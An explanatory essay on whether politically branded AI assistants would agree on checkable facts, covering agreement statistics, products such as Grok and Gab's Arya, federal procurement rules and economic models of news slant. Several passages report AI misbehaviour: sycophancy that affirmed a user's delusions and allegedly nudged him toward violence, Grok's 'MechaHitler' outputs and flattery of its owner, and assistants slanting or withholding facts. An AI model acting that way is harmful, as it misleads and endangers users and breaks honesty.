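# Would competing partisan AI assistants agree on the facts?

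## What agreement on facts means, and which assistants are on the market

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. People use them for homework, recipes and, increasingly, politics. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on political bias in these products, describes a survey finding that about one in five Americans already asked ChatGPT about politics.

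Most developers sell their AI assistants to everybody, but a few aim at one political side. A partisan assistant is one that its makers have built, tuned or marketed to reflect that side's values. If such products spread, two neighbours who vote differently may each consult an assistant that reflects their own outlook. The two assistants might well give different advice on abortion or taxes, but it is less clear whether they would agree on the crime rate, a vaccine's safety record, or what a video shows. These are checkable facts, meaning claims that agreed evidence or a public record can show to be true or false.

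Convergence means that assistants with different political leanings give the same answers to such questions. Fragmentation means that their factual answers differ along political lines, by more than any two models ordinarily differ. There are reasons to expect either. Assistants learn from much the same text and can be checked against the same public record, but their sellers also want to please their customers.

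### The layers of one dispute

Saying that AI models "disagree" can mean that their answers differ in political slant or that they make conflicting factual claims. For the Free Systems essay, researchers asked several models whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty, then showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans. The sample rated the answer from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as quite left-slanted, Gemini's as neutral, and Amazon Nova's as fairly right-slanted. Those ratings do not show whether the three models disagreed about any fact.

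Some facts on this subject can be checked. States publish how many people they executed last year and how many murders they recorded, so readers can compare an assistant's answers with those numbers.

Assistants may also differ in which facts they mention. One may lead with prisoners whom courts cleared after years on death row, and another with the victims of a murderer who killed again. Every sentence in both answers can be true, and their readers will still form different impressions. Slant means departing from the evidence, by misstatement or by selection, in the direction that an audience or owner prefers. Slant by selection is harder to catch because a fact-checker who checks the answer line by line will find nothing wrong.

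Whether executions deter murder is a causal question. Published murder rates are relevant but do not settle it, because states that execute people also differ from other states in policing, income and much else. Two careful analysts can therefore reach different conclusions from the same figures. Whether a state should execute murderers, even if doing so saves lives, is a value judgement that no factual record can settle.

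So two assistants can agree exactly on the number of executions and disagree at every later step. The boundaries between the steps also shift as evidence accumulates. That a vaccine prevents a disease is a causal claim, but after enough trials it is as easy to check as a date. Free Systems concedes that deciding when evidence counts as settled is "enormously difficult", and developers have made public mistakes. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. That kind of reticence suits a question like the death penalty but was absurd here, and Google quickly changed the response.

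### Agreement, accuracy and silence

Two assistants that agree may both be wrong. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, so a mistake that many sites have copied can easily turn up in several products. When two assistants differ over a crime rate, often one of them is right, and a compromise between their figures would be wrong. A proper test therefore needs separate scores for how well the assistants match each other and how well each matches the record.

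Some assistants do not answer at all. In autumn 2026 the US government's America.gov chatbot cited official records confirming that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, a result that President Trump disputes. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (2026), the chatbot later became unavailable and reportedly stopped answering some political questions. A tally of errors would miss such refusals. But a person who gets the election result from one assistant and an error message from another has not received the same information, so a comparison of assistants should count refusals separately.

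A between-model difference arises when two assistants answer the same user differently. One assistant may also answer two users differently because of what it knows or infers about them, which is a within-model difference. For example, one user may have mentioned a church group earlier in the conversation, and the other a union meeting. Within-model differences could split the public over facts even if everyone used the same product.

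Most tests measure only differences between models. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes, using a new chat for every question and turning off memory where available. This is the right way to compare products, but it removes the personal history that might lead an assistant to treat two users differently.

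### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages overstate agreement because some verdicts match by chance. Suppose researchers show two assistants 200 factual claims. Each assistant calls 140 of them true and 60 false, and they give the same verdict on 170, or 85%. If both had chosen verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 58% of claims on average, with both saying "true" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both saying "false" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

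Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement between two raters, takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most that was possible beyond luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it allows for more than two raters and for missing answers, which is useful when some assistants refuse.

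Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score drastically when nearly all the claims are true or nearly all are false. If both assistants call 95% of claims true, chance alone gives 90.5% agreement, and an observed 91% yields a kappa of only about 0.05. A test made up almost entirely of true statements is therefore a poor measure of whether two assistants tell true from false in the same way. The list needs a fair number of false claims, preferably ones that each side would like to believe.

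Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, so two assistants that made the same mistake on every claim would score a perfect 1. It also doesn't show which way the disagreements run. In the example, the assistants split on 30 claims, each accepting 15 that the other rejected. This is fragmentation if the conservative assistant accepted 15 claims that favor the right and the progressive one accepted 15 that favor the left. If the 30 claims are a mix of things like river lengths and tax tables, the disagreements are just noise. Kappa is 0.64 in both cases, so someone has to read the disagreements to tell which it is.

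### Why a baseline is needed

Some of that noise is always there, because models have different training cutoffs and handle ambiguous questions differently. Most also pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time. The clearest case in the Brookings tests was Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a right-wing social network. The researchers asked it each question three times, and its answers varied on 34 of 80 questions. These were mostly matters of opinion with graded options such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and Arya may be more consistent on dates and statistics. Still, anyone who asked Arya and ChatGPT each question once and counted the mismatches would mistake a good deal of random variation for political disagreement.

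The remedy is to measure a pair of models with no political difference between them as a baseline. Suppose this pair reaches a kappa of 0.70 on the same 200 claims and the partisan pair reaches 0.64. Only the gap of 0.06 might then be due to politics, and with 200 claims it could easily be due to chance. If the baseline pair also scored 0.64, the partisan pair would show no excess disagreement.

Two mainstream products may not be a suitable pair. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test for The Washington Post, found that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every contentious question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Two copies of one model that differ only in the random element of their training make a cleaner comparison, but few outsiders can produce them.

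The models should also be of similar ability. Arya sometimes garbled the answer options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". Such a model will probably make more factual errors of every kind, so comparing it with a leading model would measure the difference in ability along with any difference in politics. The direction of the errors helps to separate the two, because a model that is merely weak should err to the left about as often as to the right.

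### Where politics can enter an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a political lean can come in at four points.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Any political lean it picks up here comes from that text and may be unintended. Brookings attributes the leftward tilt of mainstream chatbots partly to the weight of Reddit and Wikipedia in their training data. Pretraining is also the expensive stage, so small partisan sellers tend to start from someone else's model. An early example is GIPPR, a 2023 chatbot named after Ronald Reagan. The company behind the TUSK web browser made it and promised conservative values, but it ran on ChatGPT, as Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* reported.

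Post-training follows a model's initial training and shapes how it answers, often using people's ratings of its responses. If the raters share an outlook, the model can pick it up, so Brookings recommends recruiting raters from across the political spectrum. A developer can also use post-training to give a model an outlook on purpose. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, which Brookings attributes to post-training.

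The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Users do not normally see it.

Retrieval is an assistant's search for outside sources while it answers, and whoever decides which sources it may use can influence the answer. Truth Search AI, the assistant on the social network owned by President Trump's media company, Truth Social, runs on the general AI search engine Perplexity, with almost nothing changed except the sources. When Brookings tested it, the assistant cited the same few conservative outlets for every query, whether or not they were relevant. Asked about public funding for broadcasters, it returned one article on the subject and others on Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes,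 so narrowing the sources changed its citations but left its opinions largely unchanged. That result may not apply to recent news, where a model has not been trained on the events and depends on what it retrieves.

An assistant can restrict its sources without being partisan. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, launched a chatbot in June that draws only on 12,000 publishers it has vetted, and it advertises this restriction as a guarantee of reliability (NewsGuard, 2026).

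### The market in late 2026

Mainstream assistants are general-purpose, and their makers present them as even-handed. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. This figure conflicts less with the Post's result than it seems to, because it covers real traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, while Schaul used only hot-button questions.

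Many conservatives do not accept the claim of even-handedness. On 1 December Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into their models' answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had left out Elon Musk, the one owner already caught building political views into a model's answers.

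Musk's company xAI developed Grok, and SpaceX, another of his companies, now offers it. Grok is the only large product with an openly political pitch. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported on the launch of version 4.20, which an xAI spokesperson called "the only non-woke AI in existence". Musk and his supporters posted comparisons to support the claim. When asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok said no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately said yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. When asked whether Trump was right to strike Iran, Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Claude and Gemini declined to choose.

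These are mostly one-word value judgements. The stolen-land question has a checkable part, the history of treaties and seizures, but a bare "no" leaves that history out. The comparisons are therefore no evidence that Grok differs from its rivals on checkable facts. It is also unclear how conservative Grok is, since Schaul found that it too cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

Arya is much further from the centre. When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. *Gab AI*, a warning from the advocacy group Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, describes Arya posting tens of thousands of replies to users who tag it on X and accuses it of spreading antisemitic conspiracy theories. Arya was still current in mid-2026, when Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your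 voting decisions, analysis shows*, listed it alongside ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek in a summary of a new comparison.

The prospects for Truth Search AI are less certain. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) covered its release as a public test in August 2025. 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity* quoted Devin Nunes, then chief executive of the company behind it, promoting it as part of the "Patriot Economy". A year later, the company had lost more than $1 billion in about eighteen months. Condon (2026), in *‘Hear it here first’*, reported that it was unwinding much of its expansion and selling traders faster access to Trump's posts. His account of the businesses it plans to keep does not mention the search tool.

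On the left, Outcry and Change Agent are tools for people who are already campaigning, and neither is an obvious substitute for ChatGPT in an ordinary household. Outcry, which Gizmodo profiled, comes from a co-founder of the Occupy Wall Street protests and gives activists a chatbot with a library of movement literature. Change Agent writes campaign material and translates into 23 languages for organisers. Community Change Action, the advocacy group that helped to launch it, wants a "language model for the movement" with a progressive worldview. Anyone who wants to compare a right-branded consumer assistant with a rival will therefore usually have to use a general one, whose makers deny having a side.

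### The executive order on neutral AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

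The two principles roughly separate checkable facts from values, but the order's definitions blur the line. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology and defines it to include both distorting factual information about race or sex and merely using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Those concepts are partly causal claims that researchers study and dispute.

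Agencies have carried out the order unevenly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took full effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause dropped the draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she could not tell exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) described a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon's head of contracting policy called compliance with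 the White House directives mandatory and supplied template language for enforcing both principles.

The order does not stop a company from selling a partisan assistant to the public. It applies only to federal purchases, and it says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. Even when selling to the government, a vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, but the order makes no such allowance for false answers to factual questions.

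## The view that assistants will converge

In January 2026 an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good as she drove her SUV in Minneapolis. People on X argued over whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Some asked Grok, the assistant built into the site, which answered that she had not. The journalist Dylan Matthews reports in *Pro-social media* that Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT gave similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, had written that Good "tried to run people over". When someone asked Grok about that post, it contradicted him, as Eric Levitz describes in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026).

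Matthews concludes that models are unlikely to disagree deeply about something as basic as what a picture shows. He calls chatbots a "converging" medium, meaning that they give a population a more uniform view of the world. His main example of a diverging medium is social media, because its algorithms show each user a different selection of posts. The printing press is an older example, because it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions that a twelfth-century monk would never have seen.

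The British philosopher Dan Williams added that people will come to share a picture closer to that of experts. In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he called language models a "technocratising" force and wrote that "They shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Levitz's article combines the two arguments.

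The Minneapolis case mixes several kinds of question. Video can show which way a car was moving, but the driver's intent has to be inferred. Another user asked whether the agent was justified in using lethal force, and Grok said no, which is a legal and moral judgement. Grok also drew on eyewitness testimony, and Levitz notes that its answer matched the consensus of mainstream news organisations. So the assistants may have agreed because they relied on the same coverage, rather than because they independently interpreted the footage the same way.

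### Why the answers would match

Matthews's first reason is that the big models learn from very similar collections of text. In The Climate Brink's *Consensus machines* (November 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains how this leads to similar answers. Pretraining favours answers that many sources give consistently over rare or new ones. Post-training then narrows the many plausible replies to the kind that people prefer. Retrieval shifts the answer towards what the retrieved documents support. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that the leading developers hire from the same few thousand researchers, who carry their training practices from one company to the next.

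Hausfather says this "consensus" is whatever the data and later training make most likely, not a vote of experts. According to The Argument, developers bring it closer to mainstream expert opinion in post-training, but a developer with other aims could train a model differently. Shared pretraining also does less to produce agreement on recent news such as the Minneapolis shooting, where an assistant with different news sources might have given a different account.

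Matthews also notes that an assistant is one central system, which behaves in much the same way for everybody until a user gives it some context. He thinks few people customise theirs enough to change how it describes the world. This is a reason to expect one assistant to give its users similar answers, but it does not show that two assistants will give the same answers. Gab's Arya is also a single system, and could give all its users the same wrong crime rate. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations, so they collect context even when users don't customise them.

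AI developers also have a commercial reason to make their models accurate, because they mainly want to sell models that do useful work. A law firm, in Levitz's example, will not pay for summaries of case law that are entertaining but wrong. Social media companies, by contrast, sell attention, so a popular falsehood earns them as much as a popular truth. Kotran (2026) makes the same point about AI developers in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, saying that they build first for lawyers, bankers, consultants and other businesses that need accurate answers. According to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, Williams argues more broadly that people across the political spectrum need reliable information.

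Levitz grants that a developer could sell accuracy to firms and ideological comfort to households. He doubts that this would work, because he thinks it is hard to add political bias to a model without making it worse for business use. His argument depends heavily on this claim. A law firm has no direct interest in what an assistant tells a teenager about vaccines, so its business protects the teenager only if a slant on vaccines would also damage the legal work. The pressure to keep corporate clients also doesn't reach every seller. Gab markets Arya to a political audience and has fewer such clients to lose than OpenAI does.

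Finally, slant can hurt an AI company when people notice it. Williams, quoted by Roper, cites the reputational and legal risks "if those systems produce dangerous or demonstrably false information". The Argument recounts that in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", within days of xAI changing its system prompt to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. xAI had to reverse many of the changes. Hausfather finds it hard to imagine many Fortune 500 companies wanting their brands associated with that behavior.

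But the MechaHitler scandal was impossible to miss. An assistant that quietly left out the murder statistics its audience disliked would embarrass its maker far less. A partisan seller's customers may even see its slant as honesty. Grok survived the scandal, and its political pitch did not change.

Some test results also support this view. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. The chatbots differed in subtle ways, but all nudged people away from extreme positions. The survey covered policy preferences and social beliefs, so the result is better evidence about the assistants' politics than about whether they agree on facts. Levitz cites a study of fact checks on X in which Grok and Perplexity agreed in most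 cases.

Even if assistants agree on the facts, their users will agree only if they believe what the assistants tell them. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams expects assistants to persuade people whom human experts could not, because they can address each person's particular doubts without getting tired or condescending. Levitz adds that these conversations are usually private, so users can admit an error without losing face. He cites a 2024 study in which believers in various conspiracy theories, including 2020 election denial, debated them with a chatbot and made lasting changes to their beliefs.

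### The comparison with network television

Matthews's model of a converging medium is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. According to a history that Matthews quotes, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s were showing the ABC, CBS or NBC newscast. With only three channels, none gained much by being different. Levitz notes that all three wanted the broadest possible audience, which discouraged them from airing unorthodox views. They also relied on the same official sources, mostly politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important institutions.

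The largest assistants do have a mass audience. According to Kotran, OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google reports more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. Kotran also cites a Pew survey finding that a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Like the networks before it, a company with that many users has a reason not to offend half of them.

The parallel is weaker on the number of sellers. Broadcast spectrum physically limited the number of networks. When cable made it easier to enter the business, Fox News and MSNBC found audiences whose politics the networks had underserved. The Argument expects the cost of computing to limit the number of AI sellers in a similar way, because only the largest companies and states can afford to run a leading model. But a partisan seller can rent one, as the makers of GIPPR and Truth Search AI did. The Argument also acknowledges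 that some older models now run on a single workstation.

Radio may be a better precedent for AI assistants than television. Burn-Murdoch groups the two together as media whose high barriers to entry favoured elites and experts. A reader commenting on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) objected that American radio was cheap enough to produce for stations to serve minority tastes, which was harder for television.

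Cheap entry does not necessarily lead assistants to give different facts. A seller that rents a mainstream model also gets most of what the model has learned, which may be why Truth Search AI scored left of centre despite its conservative sources. The network comparison works best while partisan sellers are small and depend on other companies' models, but xAI is large and trains its own. Like a cable channel, it may earn more from serving one loyal side than from competing with everyone else for the middle. Economists have modelled this choice in detail.

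### A consensus that is wrong

The networks agreed partly by leaving the same things out. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the civil rights activists who rode buses into the South to challenge segregation. Matthews tells this story himself and calls the result of the network era a "limited and slanted consensus". Levitz, who is harsher, credits the networks with broad public agreement on basic facts but says they also helped the government wage a barbaric war "in the name of lies". A viewer who suspected CBS of missing something would have learned little by switching to NBC, because NBC relied on the same officials.

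Comparing assistants may not expose errors in the sources they share. If one model misreads a table, another will probably get it right, and the user can spot the mismatch. But if the scientific literature or news reports are wrong, every model that depends on them will tend to repeat the error, and their agreement will make it look better supported than it is. Levitz worries that convergence could make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect and correct. In his worst case, an authoritarian government programs the major assistants to endorse its version of events.

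Williams shares part of this concern. He compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, which would have gathered facts scientifically and explained them to citizens and policymakers. Lippmann trusted experts to serve the public, but according to Hvylya, Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views in society. His argument requires only that assistants be better than the social media feeds people would otherwise read.

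Roper is more worried about the companies that control the leading models. He thinks they have no interest in speaking truth to power, whereas even an average media company has some.

Unlike the viewers of 1961, users can ask for what is missing. Hausfather observes that asking for the evidence against a hypothesis tends to produce a different answer. This helps people who already suspect something is missing, but Levitz thinks most people probably absorb political information passively from their surroundings, and they would not think to ask.

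Assistants that agree with each other may also still disagree with experts. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) points out that traditional media undermined the expert consensus on climate change by airing lobbyists and motivated sceptics for the sake of "balance". Many of those outlets had gatekeepers and a mass audience, which are supposed to favour expertise. A developer that wants to look fair to both parties could make the same mistake. Gemini's refusal to say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm is an extreme example.

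### The doubts of its own supporters

Hvylya reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of these models. He expects the models to matter only "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

Matthews is most troubled by sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. He suspects it becomes serious only for a minority of users, after very long conversations, and hopes the prospect of large payouts to people it has harmed will push companies to fix it, but he admits he does not know. Levitz describes a man who told ChatGPT about his paranoid delusions for months, until it began to affirm them and allegedly nudged him towards killing his mother. Such cases are rare, but Levitz sees them as extreme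 examples of how assistants often drift towards a user's views over a long conversation. He adds that a developer losing the competition for business customers might encourage this drift, because flattery keeps people engaged.

Hausfather warns that the models themselves could fragment as people seek out ones trained to reinforce their views. When he wrote, even Grok was "surprisingly consistent" in giving scientifically accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution. He saw two possible lessons in the MechaHitler episode. One, the more worrying, was that owners can easily tamper with a model, and the other was that tampering has side effects which drive customers away. A later version of Grok gave some support to the first. Its answers were generally reasonable except when users asked about Musk, whom it described as fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein.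 If developers learn to confine a distortion to chosen topics, a model could be unreliable on crime rates but still reliable on case law, so law firms would have no reason to complain.

Hausfather guesses that the market will split, with most people and companies using consensus-minded models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while weaker, more ideological ones lead "motivated users" to less factual information. Arya fits this forecast well, but Grok does not, because it is a large product with a political pitch that still gives mainstream answers on much of science. Hausfather also mentions Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia meant to replace Wikipedia in the training of some future models, which would then learn from somewhat different text than their rivals.

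## The view that sellers will slant facts to suit their audiences

Newspapers had to choose between serving the political middle and serving one loyal side long before AI assistants did. Economists have two leading models of that choice, both from the mid-2000s, and in both a publisher who cares only about profit may slant the news. Readers reward slant in one model because they enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, and in the other because they want the truth but have to guess which sources are reliable. This difference matters for partisan assistants because fact-checking and competition reduce slant much more when customers want the truth.

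### Readers who like to be agreed with

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) illustrate slant with two invented newspaper stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points and quotes an optimistic stock market strategist. Neither story contains anything false, but the first leaves out the earlier unemployment rate and the second leaves out the current one.

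The model reduces such a story to a single number. Let d be the evidence a newspaper receives and b what the reader already believes. The newspaper adds a slant, s, and prints n = d + s. A reader who buys it gets this much satisfaction:

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all and P is the price. χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts b. Because both penalties are squared, one large slant annoys the reader more than several small ones.

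To find the slant that this reader likes best, replace n with d + s and set the derivative with respect to s to zero:

−2χs − 2φ(d + s − b) = 0

s = φ(b − d) / (χ + φ)

The printed report is then a weighted average of the evidence and the reader's belief. If φ is zero, the best slant is zero whatever the reader believes, and competition between newspapers only lowers the price. As φ grows, the report moves towards the reader's belief.

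Suppose the evidence is 2, half the readers believe 0, the other half believe 4, and all weigh the two dislikes equally, so φ = χ. Readers who believe 0 like a slant of −1 best, which gives a report of 1. Readers who believe 4 like a slant of +1 best, which gives a report of 3. A reader who averages the two reports gets 2, the correct figure.

If every reader believes 0, both newspapers print 1. Competition lowers the price but does not change the slant, because a newspaper that printed 2 would please its readers less. A reader of one newspaper learns nothing more from the other. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs as a likely case, since most people in a country may share a view of Russia or China. On such a subject, rival assistants that followed this logic would give the same distorted answer.

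### How far apart rivals move

Competing newspapers slant their reports further than their readers would like. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, explains this using the economist Harold Hotelling's classic 1929 example, in which two shops on a street both end up in the middle because customers go to whichever is nearer. Competing on price gives newspapers a reason to move apart instead. If two newspapers are nearly identical, a small discount is enough to win over the other's readers, so both have to sell cheaply. If they are very different, a discount wins over fewer people and both can charge more.

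Mullainathan and Shleifer calculate how far two competing newspapers slant their reports when readers' beliefs are spread evenly around a centre and are not too far apart. Each newspaper slants towards a point one and a half times as far from the centre as its most extreme reader. If the evidence is 0 and beliefs run from −2 to 2, again with φ = χ, the readers at the two ends would like reports of −1 and 1. The newspapers slant towards −3 and 3 and print −1.5 and 1.5, so each report is more slanted than even the newspaper's most partisan reader would choose. A single newspaper with no rival would slant towards the average belief and, in this case, print 0, which is accurate.

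This result depends on competition over price, and many people use AI assistants for free. Sellers that charge nothing lack this reason to take different slants, but advertising might give them another. Shleifer describes research by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson on American cities that once had several daily newspapers, most of them openly affiliated with a party. Their estimates suggest that newspapers took different political sides partly to reduce competition for advertisers as well as readers.

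Slant also depends on ownership. A publisher who owned both newspapers would tailor each to its audience but would not slant either beyond the views of the most extreme readers, because there would be no rival to undercut. The same should hold for a developer that sold a conservative and a progressive version of its assistant.

### Reading both sides

The midpoint gave the right answer in the first example only because the evidence lay halfway between the two beliefs. If the evidence is 3, newspapers that cater to their readers print 1.5 and 3.5, and their midpoint is 2.5.

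Mullainathan and Shleifer's careful reader uses a better method, which is to combine the facts from both newspapers. In this part of their model, the evidence is a list of favourable and unfavourable facts. An optimistic newspaper slants its report by leaving out unfavourable facts, and a pessimistic one by leaving out favourable facts. A reader who combines the two reports recovers all the facts and arrives at 3. In the unemployment example, someone who read both stories could work out the rate's starting and final levels.

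Pooling fails when both newspapers slant in the same direction. If the evidence is 5, higher than either group believes, the newspapers report 2.5 and 4.5. Every fact in the more slanted one also appears in the other, so a careful reader of both still arrives at 4.5. Reading both sides is therefore least helpful when the truth would surprise everybody. Pooling also assumes that newspapers never invent facts and that each prints whatever its opponent leaves out. If an omitted fact only sometimes appears in the other newspaper, part of the slant remains.

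Xiang and Sarvary (2007), in *News Consumption and Media Bias*, cite surveys in which up to 20% of American news consumers cross-checked outlets with opposite politics. They modeled a market with two kinds of customer, those who want confirmation and those who want the truth, and found that adding truth-seekers could make the outlets more slanted. The truth-seekers may still learn more, because two outlets that leave out different facts are more useful together than two that leave out the same ones. But people who read only one outlet end up less informed.

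Most news readers are less divided than one might expect from the models. In a study of web browsing that Shleifer summarises, the average conservative's online news was about as conservative as usatoday.com and the average liberal's about as liberal as cnn.com. But reading a mainstream site is different from comparing two partisan ones. An assistant may also discourage comparison, since its answer already seems to combine many sources.

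### Readers who want the truth

Newspapers can profit from slant even when readers care only about accuracy. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) note that readers often cannot check a report, so they judge the newspaper by whether the report is plausible. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper is careless.

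Suppose a reader is 80% sure that crime fell last year (A) and thinks there is a 20% chance that it rose (B). Half of all newspapers are good and always right. The rest are poor and right 60% of the time. From this reader's point of view, a good newspaper will report A 80% of the time. A poor one will report A 56% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.6 for the times when crime fell and the newspaper got it right, plus 0.2 × 0.4 for the times when crime rose and it got it wrong. The reader's trust, meaning the probability that the newspaper is good, then changes as follows:

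After a report of A: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.56) = 59%

After a report of B: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.44) = 31%

An honest newspaper that finds that crime rose therefore loses more than a third of its reader's trust, even though the reader has reasoned correctly and doesn't want to be flattered.

Gentzkow and Shapiro then ask what a poor newspaper will do about it. They consider only newspapers whose evidence is strong enough to outweigh the reader's belief, which rules out a newspaper that is right 60% of the time facing a reader who is 80% sure. If the reader is instead 70% sure of A and poor newspapers are right 75% of the time, honest reports of A and B leave trust at 54% and 43%. The reader expects a good newspaper to report B 30% of the time, and a poor newspaper's evidence to point to B 40% of the time. If nobody can ever check the reports, the poor newspaper changes a quarter of its B findings to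 A. It then reports B exactly as often as a good newspaper would, so the reader can't tell the two apart by their reports.

This slant may benefit nobody. Readers get worse information, and the publisher earns less than it could have from honest reports. But the publisher cannot prove that its reports are honest, and readers trust it less each time it honestly reports B.

### Checking and competition

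A newspaper has less reason to slant its reports when readers may later learn the truth. Suppose the evidence of a poor newspaper points to B, and its editors had no opinion beforehand. If nobody checks, printing A instead of B raises trust from 43% to 54%, a gain of 11 points. If the truth does emerge, a correct report raises trust to 57%, while a wrong one reduces it to zero, because good newspapers never make mistakes. The evidence is right three times out of four, so printing B then gives average trust of 43% and printing A only 14%, a loss of 29 points. If profit rises in step with trust, printing B is more profitable once the chance of verification exceeds about 28%.

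Competitors can provide the verification. In the model, independent competitors that learn the truth report it to protect their own reputations, and slant disappears if there are enough of them. If one company owns all the newspapers, each confirms what the others print, and adding more newspapers does not reduce slant.

Slant also depends on the make-up of the audience. When readers hold opposite beliefs, Gentzkow and Shapiro find that two newspapers may divide them up and slant in opposite directions, but only if checking is rare enough. Both groups may also read the same honest newspaper, or split evenly between two honest ones. A newspaper with equal numbers of readers on each side has no reason to slant, because it would lose trust on one side as it gained trust on the other. This supports the argument that assistants with a mass audience will converge.

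The two models differ most on what happens when a rival exposes slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, imagine a left-wing outlet that ignores evidence of corruption by a Democratic politician until a competitor points out the omission. Customers who wanted to avoid such stories stay, but those who had thought the outlet reliable may leave. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to prevent outright distortions and the omission of major facts, but they are less sure that it prevents subtle spin.

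Press coverage of the Crédit Mobilier scandal in the 1870s fits the view that sellers slant facts to suit their audiences. When the New York Sun accused a group of mainly Republican congressmen of taking bribes, the Republican Philadelphia Evening Bulletin called the charges "Political Slanders". In the early weeks, Republican newspapers printed fewer of the key facts than Democratic and independent ones. The Republican papers eventually printed just as many, presumably because editors knew that some of their readers would hear the truth elsewhere.

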